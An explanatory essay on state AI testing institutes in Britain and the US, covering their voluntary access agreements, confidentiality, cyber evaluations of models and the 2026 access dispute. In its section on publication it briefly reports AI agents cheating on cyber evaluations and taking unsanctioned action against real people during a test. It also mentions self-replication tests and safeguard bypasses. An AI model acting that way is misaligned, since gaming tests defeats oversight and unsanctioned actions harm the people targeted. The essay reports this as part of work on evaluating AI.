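# State AI testing institutes as a source of public reassurance

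## What the institutes are and why governments expect them to reassure

State AI testing institutes are government bodies that measure what the most capable AI models can do and how well safeguards stop them from helping with harmful requests. These models are the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their developers often let an institute test a new model before release, under voluntary agreements whose terms are largely confidential. Britain founded the first institute in November 2023, and several other governments have followed.

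Ministers present this testing as a reason for people to worry less about AI. Yet in most countries, including Britain and the United States, the institutes can neither approve a model nor stop one, and the British institute has said since its founding that it does not declare models safe. It is therefore less clear than ministers' speeches suggest what the public should be confident in, and why.

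### Two institutes and a network

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced the AI Safety Institute at the Royal Society in London on 26 October 2023 and launched it a week later at the AI Safety Summit, a meeting of governments and developers at Bletchley Park. The institute built on a taskforce into which the government had already put £100m, according to *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the abbreviation AISI fits both names.

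Three months after its launch, the AI Safety Institute (2024) had two dozen researchers. The AI Security Institute now claims more than 100 technical staff and £66m a year. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put the whole workforce at roughly 100 in May 2026, so one of the two counts is imprecise. It also put total government funding for the institute at £360m. In October 2026 the government promised a further £120m (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

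The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the Commerce Department, and has had three names in three years. President Biden's 2023 executive order created it as the U.S. AI Safety Institute. On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", while the centre would keep their systems secure (MeriTalk, *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand*). In September 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). The centre's official page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence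 (CAISSI)*. Below, "CAISI" refers to the body under all three names.

CAISI has much less money than AISI. Members of the House of Representatives, in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), put its share of the previous year's appropriation at $10m. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) gives $11m and a request for $28m in fiscal 2027. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, counted about $15m including a loan, and estimated that even a limited version of the centre would need $26m a year. AISI's £66m is about $88m at the exchange rate The New York Times used, or about eight times NIST's $11m figure for CAISI.

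Both bodies moved closer to the head of government in 2026. In July, AISI moved to the Cabinet Office when the prime minister broke up its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* lists AI strategy and public sector AI adoption in the same transfer, so the department that houses AISI must now also spread AI through the civil service. In October, the White House was planning to bring in three senior CAISI officials, according to The Information, cited in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

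An international network links the two to their counterparts. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to DSIT's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. AISI, CAISI and the network all dropped the word "safety" from their names within ten months of one another.

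### Testing without a licence

A developer can release a model whatever AISI or CAISI finds, without the approval that a drug company needs from a regulator before selling a new medicine. AISI's founding paper, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), states that the institute is not a regulator and will not be responsible for release decisions. CAISI's remit, as NIST sets it out, consists of voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattack and chemical weapons, and assessments of foreign models, and it gives the centre no say over release. CAISI is also charged with guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

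In Britain this was at first a deliberate choice. Sunak told the Royal Society that his government would not "rush to regulate", partly on principle and partly because nobody could write sensible laws for a technology they did not yet understand. In the meantime, the government offered testing. His Labour successors then promised legislation, pledging in a ministerial statement on the UK Parliament website to place binding requirements on the few companies that build the most powerful systems and to strengthen the institute's role. Mondaq noted in *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* that no such bill had appeared by September 2026. In Washington, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) has a section on CAISI, but it is a discussion draft with no legal force.

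Ministers therefore rely on asking developers to cooperate. In October 2026 Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, told developers that they should not release a system if they could not control its risks. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, replied in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the accompanying package contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". Even access for testing depends on consent. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* cites reports from the month before that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until an American review was over.

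### Trust, trustworthiness, reassurance and legitimacy

Trust is the attitude of relying on another party to do something and expecting that they will. Trustworthiness is the competence, honesty and reliability that would justify that attitude. A survey on whether people "trust AI" measures only the attitude. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, who discussed trust in *A Question of Trust*, her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, has long argued that more trust is the wrong aim. In her view, people should trust only those who deserve it, and for that they need evidence about particular parties doing particular things.

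Trust can be higher or lower than is deserved. Bernard Madoff's clients trusted him for decades while he ran a Ponzi scheme. In 2009 the inspector general of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, concluded that the regulator's examinations had made matters worse, because they found no fraud and so gave Madoff credibility with new investors. Trust is too low when an honest and skilled mechanic opens a garage in a town where the last one cheated everybody, and drivers stay away, which hurts them as much as it hurts her.

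AISI can offer some evidence of competence and honesty, two of O'Neill's three criteria. On competence, it has hired from the intelligence agencies, universities and AI developers, and The New York Times reported that some recruits gave up multimillion-dollar packages for salaries capped at £145,000 for all but senior staff. On honesty, its chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. The third criterion, reliability, means doing the job the same way whatever the result, which is harder for outsiders to judge because the institute keeps much of its research private.

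Reassurance here means a reduction in worry, among the public or in politics, whether or not that reduction is justified. Earned reassurance is justified because it rests on evidence that outsiders can check, and because the body giving it would have withheld it if the evidence had been bad. An inspector who would report "all fine" whatever the inspection found gives nobody a reason to worry less, even when the report is true.

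In a 1995 article on how organisations manage legitimacy, the sociologist Mark Suchman defined it as a general perception that what an organisation does is desirable, proper or appropriate by the norms and beliefs of the society around it. Legitimacy in this sense depends on what the audience perceives, and Suchman observed that an organisation can depart widely from the norms and keep its legitimacy as long as nobody notices. Some political theorists think this definition requires too little. They hold that a decision is legitimate only if its makers could justify it to the people it affects. An institute could easily have legitimacy in Suchman's sense and lack it in theirs, for instance if the public approved of its tests but had no means of finding out what they had shown.

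### What officials have promised

Sunak argued for the institute on the grounds that the only people testing AI for safety were its developers, who did not always understand what their models might become capable of. Competition also pushed them to build quickly, so the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework". He said that only governments could properly assess risks to national security, and only states had the "power and legitimacy" to keep their people safe. He used the phrase "peace of mind" three times in that speech, and again a week later in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

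Sunak was still using the homework comparison in 2026, when he told The New York Times that marking was a job for democratic institutions. While he was prime minister, one expert objected, in a response circulated by the Science Media Centre, a press office for scientists, that he had ruled out letting companies mark their own work and then seemed content to let them go on doing so. This criticism is a little unfair, because AISI does run its own tests, but the institute lacks a teacher's usual power to fail the pupil.

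The UK government has wanted a reassured public for economic reasons from the start, though its wording has changed. In the 2023 founding paper, DSIT wrote that the institute would improve the safety of advanced AI and so "pave the way for increased adoption". In February 2025, announcing the new name in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, DSIT expected the revitalised institute to "boost public confidence in AI and drive its uptake across the economy", linking adoption to public confidence where the earlier paper had linked it to safety. One sentence in a press release is limited evidence of a shift, and Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, insisted in the same announcement that the institute's work would not change. Still, later statements follow the newer pattern. In its December 2025 announcement about the network, DSIT called public trust "vital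 to AI adoption", and Narayan described trust as a necessity and the foundation of progress. The 2026 Budget, in the passage that Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) quotes, makes AI's opportunities conditional on the technology being "trusted and secure".

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an essay the AI Security Institute published when it was still the AI Safety Institute, makes a more careful version of the claim. It argues that outside tests often have legitimacy because the tester is independent and free of conflicts of interest, and that they support public confidence by removing real or perceived bias from the checking of a company's claims. This at least gives a reason why the public might be right to listen. Its weakness is that independence from developers is not the only kind that matters, since a government that wants citizens to adopt AI also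 has an interest in the outcome. Developers have an interest too, and the institute recorded in 2024 that the leading ones had agreed a "shared objective of supporting public trust in AI safety".

American officials talk about this differently. Lutnick's statement on the renaming was about innovation and national security, and NIST's budget request justifies the extra money for CAISI by citing "global adoption of American AI" and dominance over foreign competitors. Officials hardly mention reassuring ordinary Americans. If CAISI's work is meant to reassure anyone, the more obvious audience is the customers for American technology.

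### A test that certifies nothing

AISI's account of its own work is much more modest than these promises. In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute said that its evaluations were preliminary, that they were not comprehensive assessments of a system's safety, and that "the goal is not to designate any system as 'safe.'" It did not warrant the accuracy of its feedback to developers, and it described itself as a "secondary check" and a supplementary layer of oversight. The founding paper had already said that evaluations might fail to find the limits of a model's capabilities or to provide assurance that its safeguards work. In the essay that credits independent tests with supporting public confidence, the AI Security Institute also wrote that the science was too young for those tests to serve as certification.

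The modesty has good technical reasons. A test shows what a model did under the conditions the testers created. Users may later get more out of the model with better prompts, additional training or software tools, and AISI has said that it is far from achieving all that a determined attacker could. A failed attempt to extract dangerous help is therefore weak evidence that nobody could succeed, and weaker still if the testers had only a few days.

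Ministers thus cite an institute that certifies nothing as a reason for confidence. This is consistent if the confidence is in the checking. A citizen can reasonably feel reassured that skilled people outside the companies attack each major model and report the weaknesses they find to its developer. There is evidence that this does some good. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, says that the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way to bypass a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement. Developers work on safeguards anyway, so AISI cannot take credit for all of that improvement, but its reports to them plausibly helped.

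However, ministers mostly speak of public confidence in AI, which means confidence in the products rather than in the institute. AISI's findings about those products are mixed at best. In the same December release, DSIT acknowledged that every system tested remained open to some form of bypass, and ended the sentence with "huge strides are being made". The New York Times reported in 2026 that the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. A reader who saw only these results might reasonably trust AISI more and the models less.

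The founding paper describes the tests as an early warning system, which is a fair guide to how much comfort they justify. Like a smoke alarm, the tests don't certify that anything is safe, but they still improve safety if the developer acts on their warnings.

Confidence in "AI" also covers much that the institute does not examine. Sunak promised in 2023 that it would explore all the risks, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. When the government renamed the institute in 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This narrowed the official remit, but the promise of public confidence stayed as broad as before. The remit still includes chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and the institute still studies how AI systems influence people's views.

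### Who is supposed to feel reassured

Official statements tend to refer to "the public" or "trust" in general, but they have at least three audiences. Evidence that should satisfy one audience may be useless to another.

Most people will never read a test report, and it would be unreasonable to expect them to. They need to know whether somebody competent and independent of the company examined the model, which dangers the testers looked for, and what happens when they find something bad. Which dangers they looked for is easily overlooked. A parent who worries about what a chatbot tells a teenager, or a clerk who worries about her job, learns almost nothing from hearing that experts tested whether a model would help someone make anthrax. If they feel reassured anyway, they are reassured about a risk that nobody examined.

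Legislators have to decide whether the voluntary arrangement is good enough or should be replaced with law, and how much to spend on it. The system's record matters more to these decisions than the safety of any one model. Legislators would want to know which models developers held back from the institute and how often a finding led a company to fix something or delay a release. Kyle's *Letter AI Security Institute* (2025), to the chair of a House of Commons select committee, explained instead that the new name brought the institute "into line with public expectations". Reassuring legislators has the largest consequences, because a parliament that believes the testing works has less reason to legislate.

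Organisations that buy AI, such as hospitals, banks and ministries, need the most detail. They have to know how often a particular version of a model fails at the task they will use it for, whether its safeguards still work once it is connected to their data and software, and whether the results will hold after the developer's next update. AISI's tests for catastrophic misuse were never meant to check whether a model summarises a hospital's patient notes correctly. CAISI comes closer to meeting these buyers' needs. It has published assessments of Chinese models that a company might consider adopting, and NIST reports that the centre has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the federal government's purchasing, to support AI evaluation. Buyers can at least act on such information by choosing another supplier or not buying.

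## How a confidential test runs from access to publication

Most of a test happens in private between the institute and the developer. Outsiders can usually find out that the two cooperate, and can sometimes read a result, but they see little of the steps in between, which determine how much the result is worth.

### The agreement

Tests of unreleased models rest on voluntary agreements, and the British government has published two documents that could be mistaken for such agreements. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) is mainly about public services, science and business. Its only sentence on AISI commits both sides to continuing a research collaboration on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems, and the memorandum contains no terms for testing. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and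 Google DeepMind* (December 2025) goes a little further, promising AISI "priority technical access" to the company's most advanced models over a 36-month term. It does not define "priority", so AISI might get a model six weeks before release or only the day before.

Neither memorandum is legally binding. The ministry that then ran AISI discussed both access for testers and a possible "Gemini for Government" offer to departments in its memorandum with Google DeepMind, but the document states that taking part will neither help nor harm the company in future procurement.

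Both memoranda allow for separate, binding agreements, and a more detailed arrangement presumably exists. In a September 2026 letter quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, referred to "long-standing arrangements to test models from major AI developers". The text of those arrangements doesn't appear to be public, and nobody seems to have obtained it through a freedom-of-information request. Developers evidently don't mind publishing broader memoranda, since the Australian Government (2026) also published one with Anthropic in April.

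The American position is similar. The centre signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes each as a framework for access to the company's major new models. In May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) said that the two older partnerships continued under updated memoranda. Outsiders know the terms only from a short press release, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements allow tests before and after release, let evaluators from other parts of government take part, and support testing in classified environments. NIST added that the drafting left enough flexibility to respond to rapid advances in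 AI. That flexibility is sensible, but it means the text might not settle very much even if NIST published it.

The most important unknown is whether a developer may review a report before publication, or veto it. The two British memoranda and NIST's press release don't address this, and the public record is compatible with either arrangement. A right to correct errors and remove trade secrets would be ordinary, but with a right of veto, the public would read only results that developers found acceptable.

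### The model and the conditions of the test

The developer next supplies a model, and the version matters a great deal. In spring 2026 AISI tested two versions of an Anthropic model, both named Claude Mythos Preview, about a month apart. The newer one completed a simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for the older, and finished a second simulation that the older one had failed, according to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. AISI sometimes specifies the version it tested. A November 2025 entry in its list of posts, *Updates on AISI's work*, refers to a "pre-release snapshot" of Claude Opus 4.5. Without such labels, outsiders cannot tell how close the tested version was to the one on sale.

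The next condition is whether the model still has its safeguards. Testers measuring what a model can do need it without them, because they can't tell from a refusal whether the model could have done the task. NIST reports that developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. Testing the safeguards themselves requires leaving them on, and testers find weaknesses faster if they know how the safeguards are built. The AI Security Institute wrote in September 2025 that Anthropic and OpenAI had supplied tools and details of safeguards that were not public for this kind of work.

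A reader who doesn't know which set-up produced a result can misjudge it in either direction. A model tested without safeguards will look more dangerous than the product customers can use. A safeguard that government experts broke using inside knowledge may still stop most criminals. AISI is inconsistent in reporting the set-up. When it published results for two OpenAI models in December 2026, it stated that they had run without the usual safeguards and against no human defenders, as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported. Its post on Mythos Preview in April did not mention safeguards.

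Outsiders know least about how long testing takes. No published document sets a minimum period, and AISI's post on Mythos Preview does not say when testing began or ended. The post does give the limit on computing, which is a partial substitute. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text a model reads and writes, and the model was still improving when it reached that limit. In mid-2026 AISI published a study showing that higher limits change how capable a model appears, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve, and even how fast the whole field seems to advance. A test that is short or uses little computing will therefore tend to make a model look less capable than it is, which could reassure the public more than it should.

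Finally, the testers choose which dangers to examine. The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) lists cyberattack, chemistry and biology, autonomy (how long a model can work unaided), loss of human control, safeguards, and effects on society. AISI's methods range from question sets that a computer marks to studies in which volunteers attempt a task with and without AI, and it does not use every method in every domain. The report is public, but readers can seldom find out which tests AISI ran on a particular model. The Mythos Preview post, for example, covers only cyber and leaves open whether AISI also tested that model for biological risks.

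### The report to the developer

Testers then tell the developer what they found. Outsiders see almost none of this stage, though most of the direct benefit should come from it, because the developer can fix a weakness before many people use the model.

The fullest public account dates from September 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each described about a year of work with AISI and CAISI. CyberScoop reported that, by the companies' own account, the government researchers had found previously unknown vulnerabilities and attack techniques. AISI published a post at the same time welcoming the companies' accounts. Companies usually prefer not to announce flaws in their products, so the basic claim is believable. But when the tester and the developer publish together, neither has much reason to mention any warning the developer ignored.

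One of the few totals appears in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), which credits AISI with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment tests and links to the annual report of AISI's parent department. A count of problems fixed would be better evidence of safety, as would a list of releases that developers delayed because of a finding, but neither seems to be public. NIST describes the American agreements as "driving voluntary product improvements" but gives no example. A developer could receive a worrying report and release the model unchanged without breaking any published term.

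### What reaches the public

Publication has taken four main forms, and they differ in who does the writing and whether the reader learns which model failed.

The British and American institutes began with joint reports on single models, publishing one on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November 2024 and one on OpenAI's o1 on 18 December. Each title included the model's name and the words "pre-deployment evaluation", so readers could connect an official test with a particular product. AISI's list of posts up to late October 2026 contains no later joint report of this kind on an American model. The next joint assessment with CAISI in that list, from July 2026, covers Kimi K3, a Chinese model that the institutes found to be behind the leading American models on cyber.

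An institute's findings can also reach the public through system cards, which developers write and which always identify the model. However, the developer decides how much of a finding to include and how to word it, and can refer to outside testers without naming them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety and security report that serves as a system card, gives about one page to independent external testing in general and another to such testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, according to its contents page.

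AISI's own posts are more informative. Several name the model in the title, including those on Mythos Preview, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra. Others report a general pattern, as in July 2026, when AISI announced that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations but named no model or developer in its summary. To its credit, AISI has also published bad news about itself. In 2026 it disclosed that, during a routine cyber test, AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". In October it published a follow-up analysis naming the model involved, Anthropic's Mythos 5, which suggests that AISI does not publish only what suits it and its partners.

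The Trends Report is the most ambitious publication and also the hardest to use for judging a product. It draws on two years of tests covering more than 30 systems, and its charts mostly follow the best score that any model had reached by a given date. They show, for instance, that success on tests of whether a model could copy itself to other computers rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The roughly 40-fold improvement in safeguards also comes from these tests, but AISI found that protection varies between models. A hospital choosing a supplier would want to know which models had weak safeguards, but the executive summary does not name them. AISI explains that the report is meant to show broad trends and not to "benchmark or compare specific models or developers".

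Pooled results may be good enough for a legislator, since laws deal with the technology as a whole. Pooling also let AISI publish findings that it might not have been free to publish one model at a time, but it means that no developer has to answer for any particular number.

Outsiders sometimes cannot even learn whether a test took place. In January 2026 a parliamentarian noted that Google DeepMind had given AISI early access to Gemini 3, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on which models it had tested or obtained, citing commercial and security sensitivities. He added that AISI aims to publish results where it can (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

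Parliament has also had trouble getting answers in person. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained to de Zoete on 7 September 2026 that a request to meet the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The date eventually proposed fell during a recess, when members were unavailable (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). This may only have been poor scheduling.

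### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It limited access to a small number of trusted organisations, arguing that the model was too powerful for general release.

AISI published its findings six days later, on 13 April, a date confirmed by MLex (2026). The main result in the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* came from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the simulation, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. On separate expert-level exercises, which no model could do before April 2025, it succeeded 73% of the time.

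AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once given access to the network. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, because its simulated networks had no active defenders and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms.

Two days later, on 15 April, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and the security minister, Dan Jarvis, wrote an open letter to business leaders, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They said AISI had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model we have previously assessed". They asked companies to discuss cyber risk at board level, obtain a basic security certificate and sign up for official warnings. They left out the uncertainty about well-defended systems. That does little harm here, because a firm should update its software however that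 uncertainty is resolved.

The ministers also wrote that, by AISI's assessment, the capabilities of leading models were doubling every four months, down from an earlier figure of eight. The Trends Report had given the eight-month figure for the length of cyber tasks that models could complete. The four-month figure is not in AISI's post on Mythos Preview, and AISI did not publish its post on the speed of cyber progress until May, so for some weeks business leaders had no obvious place to check it.

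Kendall and Jarvis presented the test result as a reason to worry and the institute as a reason for confidence in the government, which thanks to AISI could have an "independently verified, robust assessment" of what AI can do. This use of testing is more defensible than claiming that products are safe, but outsiders could check the claim only in part. They could read the scores, the number of attempts, the computing budget and the caveats, but not when Anthropic had supplied the model, what AISI had told the company privately, or what the company had changed in response. Part of the timing emerged on 16 June, when a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, before their release (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

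### Why so much stays private

Some of what testers learn is dangerous. In one AISI study, people without scientific training who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for a piece of virus laboratory work, compared with people who had only the internet. A complete account of that study would include the plans. Even the questions in a good biology test are hazardous, because they identify where an attacker would need help. A working method of getting past a model's safeguards is also dangerous to publish, because criminals could use it until the developer fixes the weakness. AISI therefore withholds the details of its high-risk tasks. It does publish some methods, and in February 2026 it released an automated technique for defeating the best-defended systems.

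Disclosure also makes tests less reliable. Developers train models on text from the internet, so a published question can end up in the training data of the next model, which may then answer from memory. A developer that knows which attacks the testers use could also block those and leave similar ones open. Replacing a test can take months of work. AISI's chemistry and biology question sets have more than 280 questions each, with scores from human experts for comparison. The cyber test that it used for its December 2026 results took five months to design, build and secure, and an OpenAI model solved it in just over five hours, according to The Jakarta Post.

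Trade secrets are another obstacle to publication. In-depth testing shows officials how a company builds its safeguards, and often products it has not announced. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and publishing those models' scores would have told competitors what was coming. No company would cooperate on such terms for long. Some of the conflict between publication and confidentiality may have a technical solution. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, notes that CAISI began working in March with OpenMined, a non-profit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential.

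The last reason is that AISI has very little bargaining power, because it relies on developers' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out. If AISI published a damaging result against a developer's wishes and the developer then stopped supplying models, the public would know more about one product but be less well protected against every later one, because nobody in government would see the flaws in time to report them. On this view, a private warning that gets a flaw fixed is worth more than a public report that changes nothing. This argument deserves serious attention, especially from people who care more about preventing harm than about transparency for its own sake.

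But these reasons don't all justify the same amount of secrecy. Hazard and the risk of spoiling tests are good reasons to hide tasks and methods, but they don't seem to justify hiding that a test took place, how long it lasted or whether the safeguards were on. The commercial argument mostly stops applying on the day of release. The goodwill argument could justify hiding anything a developer might dislike, including the findings the public would most want to know, so without limits it would justify far too much secrecy.

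The British government's conduct suggests that some of the secrecy is optional. In January Narayan would not say which companies had given AISI their models. In June a minister volunteered the names of two such models in the Lords, and officials named more in September and October. Perhaps the information was no longer sensitive in each case. But if a government confirms access when it has good news and otherwise declines to comment, the public cannot tell what a refusal to comment means.

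American testing may become even more closed. Classified testing lets CAISI use information about real threats that it could never show to uncleared researchers, which should make the tests better. Any classified finding must stay secret by law, whatever the developer prefers.

### The access dispute of September and October 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved partners only on 1 September 2026 and did not give it to AISI. ITPro described this as the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model, and noted that comparable American bodies had received it. In a letter to Byrne, de Zoete wrote that Anthropic had made clear at the time of release that no organisation outside the United States had access. British officials told the Financial Times that they saw signs of a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

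Anthropic did not respond when ITPro asked for comment. It may have had little choice about withholding Mythos 5.1 from British testers. In June the US government had imposed temporary export restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which cut off foreign users, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, started testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, but it did not get Mythos 5.1 either. A company in that position might well keep a new model within the United States even if it had no objection to British testers. The Cabinet Office did not criticise Anthropic and pointed instead to AISI's recent test of GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

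The problem soon affected more than one company. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. According to Politico, cited by ITPro, the reported White House request to put American review first concerned these models and came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official told Politico that this "has been our policy with every new frontier model". If so, AISI's earlier pre-release access had also depended either on Washington finishing its review first or on nobody enforcing the policy. Neither government has said which explanation is correct.

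The American review is also opaque. Since the summer, Washington has run a voluntary process for vetting the most powerful models before release. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had declined to publish its AI security framework, and that organisations from the left and the right had signed a letter asking for it. They warned that a lack of accountability would probably lead to a loss of public trust. Semafor also reported fears in Britain that only Washington would get to review the most advanced models. British citizens would then have to rely on tests run by a foreign government under unpublished rules.

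Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. It restricted the model to vetted cybersecurity experts and voluntarily gave the American government early access (Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*). On 11 October, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cited a Telegraph report that the White House had reversed its decision to block British testers. The next day, Narayan said in a speech at Imperial College London that AISI was evaluating "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes him as saying that the government had spent several weeks working with Washington and the developers to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release. Until then, according to The Indian Express, ministers had never confirmed any wider loss of access by AISI.

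Narayan said he was very confident that AISI would be able to test the latest models. He also conceded that a country reliant on somebody else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He named only Argon, so it was unclear from his announcement whether AISI had ever received Opus 5.5, Sol or Luna, which had all been on sale for almost three weeks by then.

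## What a published, partial or missing result tells an outsider

After Narayan's speech, outsiders could only guess whether AISI had tested Claude Opus 5.5 and found nothing, tested it and found something bad, or never received it. Each possibility would justify a different level of worry, and people who hear nothing still have to decide how worried to be. They could use probability theory to work this out if they knew how often the test is wrong and how the institute decides what to publish. They know neither, so the example that follows uses invented figures.

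### A test with known error rates

Suppose 20% of new models have a serious flaw, such as safeguards that an ordinary criminal could get past. A test finds the flaw in 70% of the models that have one and wrongly reports one in 10% of the models that don't. These figures are invented and are not estimates for AISI, CAISI or any real model. Applied to 1,000 models, they give the following counts.

| | Bad result | Clean result | Total |
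|---|---|---|---|
| Seriously flawed | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Sound | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

Suppose the institute publishes every result. Of the 780 models with a clean result, 60 are flawed, so a clean result lowers the chance that a model is flawed from 20% to about 7.7%. Of the 220 models with a bad result, 140 are flawed, so a bad result raises that chance to about 63.6%.

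Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the same answers. Before the test, the odds of a flaw are 1 to 4. The rule multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of the result if the model is flawed divided by the chance of the same result if the model is sound. For a clean result the ratio is 0.3/0.9, or one third, which makes the odds 1 to 12. For a bad result it is 0.7/0.1, or 7, which makes them 7 to 4. A high detection rate is not enough to make a test informative. If a test flagged 70% of flawed models and 70% of sound ones, the ratio would be 1 and the odds would not change.

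In the example, the test wrongly flags only one sound model in ten, but more than a third of its alarms are false because sound models are much more common than flawed ones. This is a good reason for an institute to double-check a bad result before publishing it. A reader's conclusion also depends on how common they thought flaws were beforehand. Someone who thought that half of all models were flawed would still put the risk at 25% after a clean result, so two people can reason correctly from the same report and disagree about whether to be reassured.

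### When outsiders hear only that a test took place

Now suppose the institute announces only that it has tested a model. The model might be one of the 780 or one of the 220, and the average risk across both groups is the 20% that outsiders started with. The institute would have made the same announcement whatever it had found, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists four options for what evaluators working inside a developer's offices can publish: nothing, a statement that the review occurred, a summary report or a detailed report. An institute that goes from publishing nothing to stating that a review occurred gives outsiders no reason to worry less about the model.

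This changes if a bad result has consequences that outsiders can see. If a regulator kept every model with a bad result off the market, outsiders could infer that any model on sale had a clean result, and its risk would be 7.7%. Patients rely on this kind of regulation when they take a licensed medicine without reading the trials. AISI and CAISI can't keep models off the market, though a developer might hold one back voluntarily. If developers held back half of the models with bad results, the risk for a tested model on sale would be about 14.6%. Outsiders could use that figure only if they knew how often developers held models back.

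The example also assumes that the institute chooses models without regard to their risk, but real institutes do consider it. The AI Security Institute wrote in its essay on early lessons that it had focused on systems likely to match or surpass the best available. These are probably the most dangerous systems, and if so, news of a test should make outsiders slightly more worried. But a developer who expects an embarrassing result may withhold the model. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

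### Why silence should give bad news away, and often doesn't

Even if institutes or developers publish only the good results, the public need not end up with too favorable a picture, as two economists showed in 1981.

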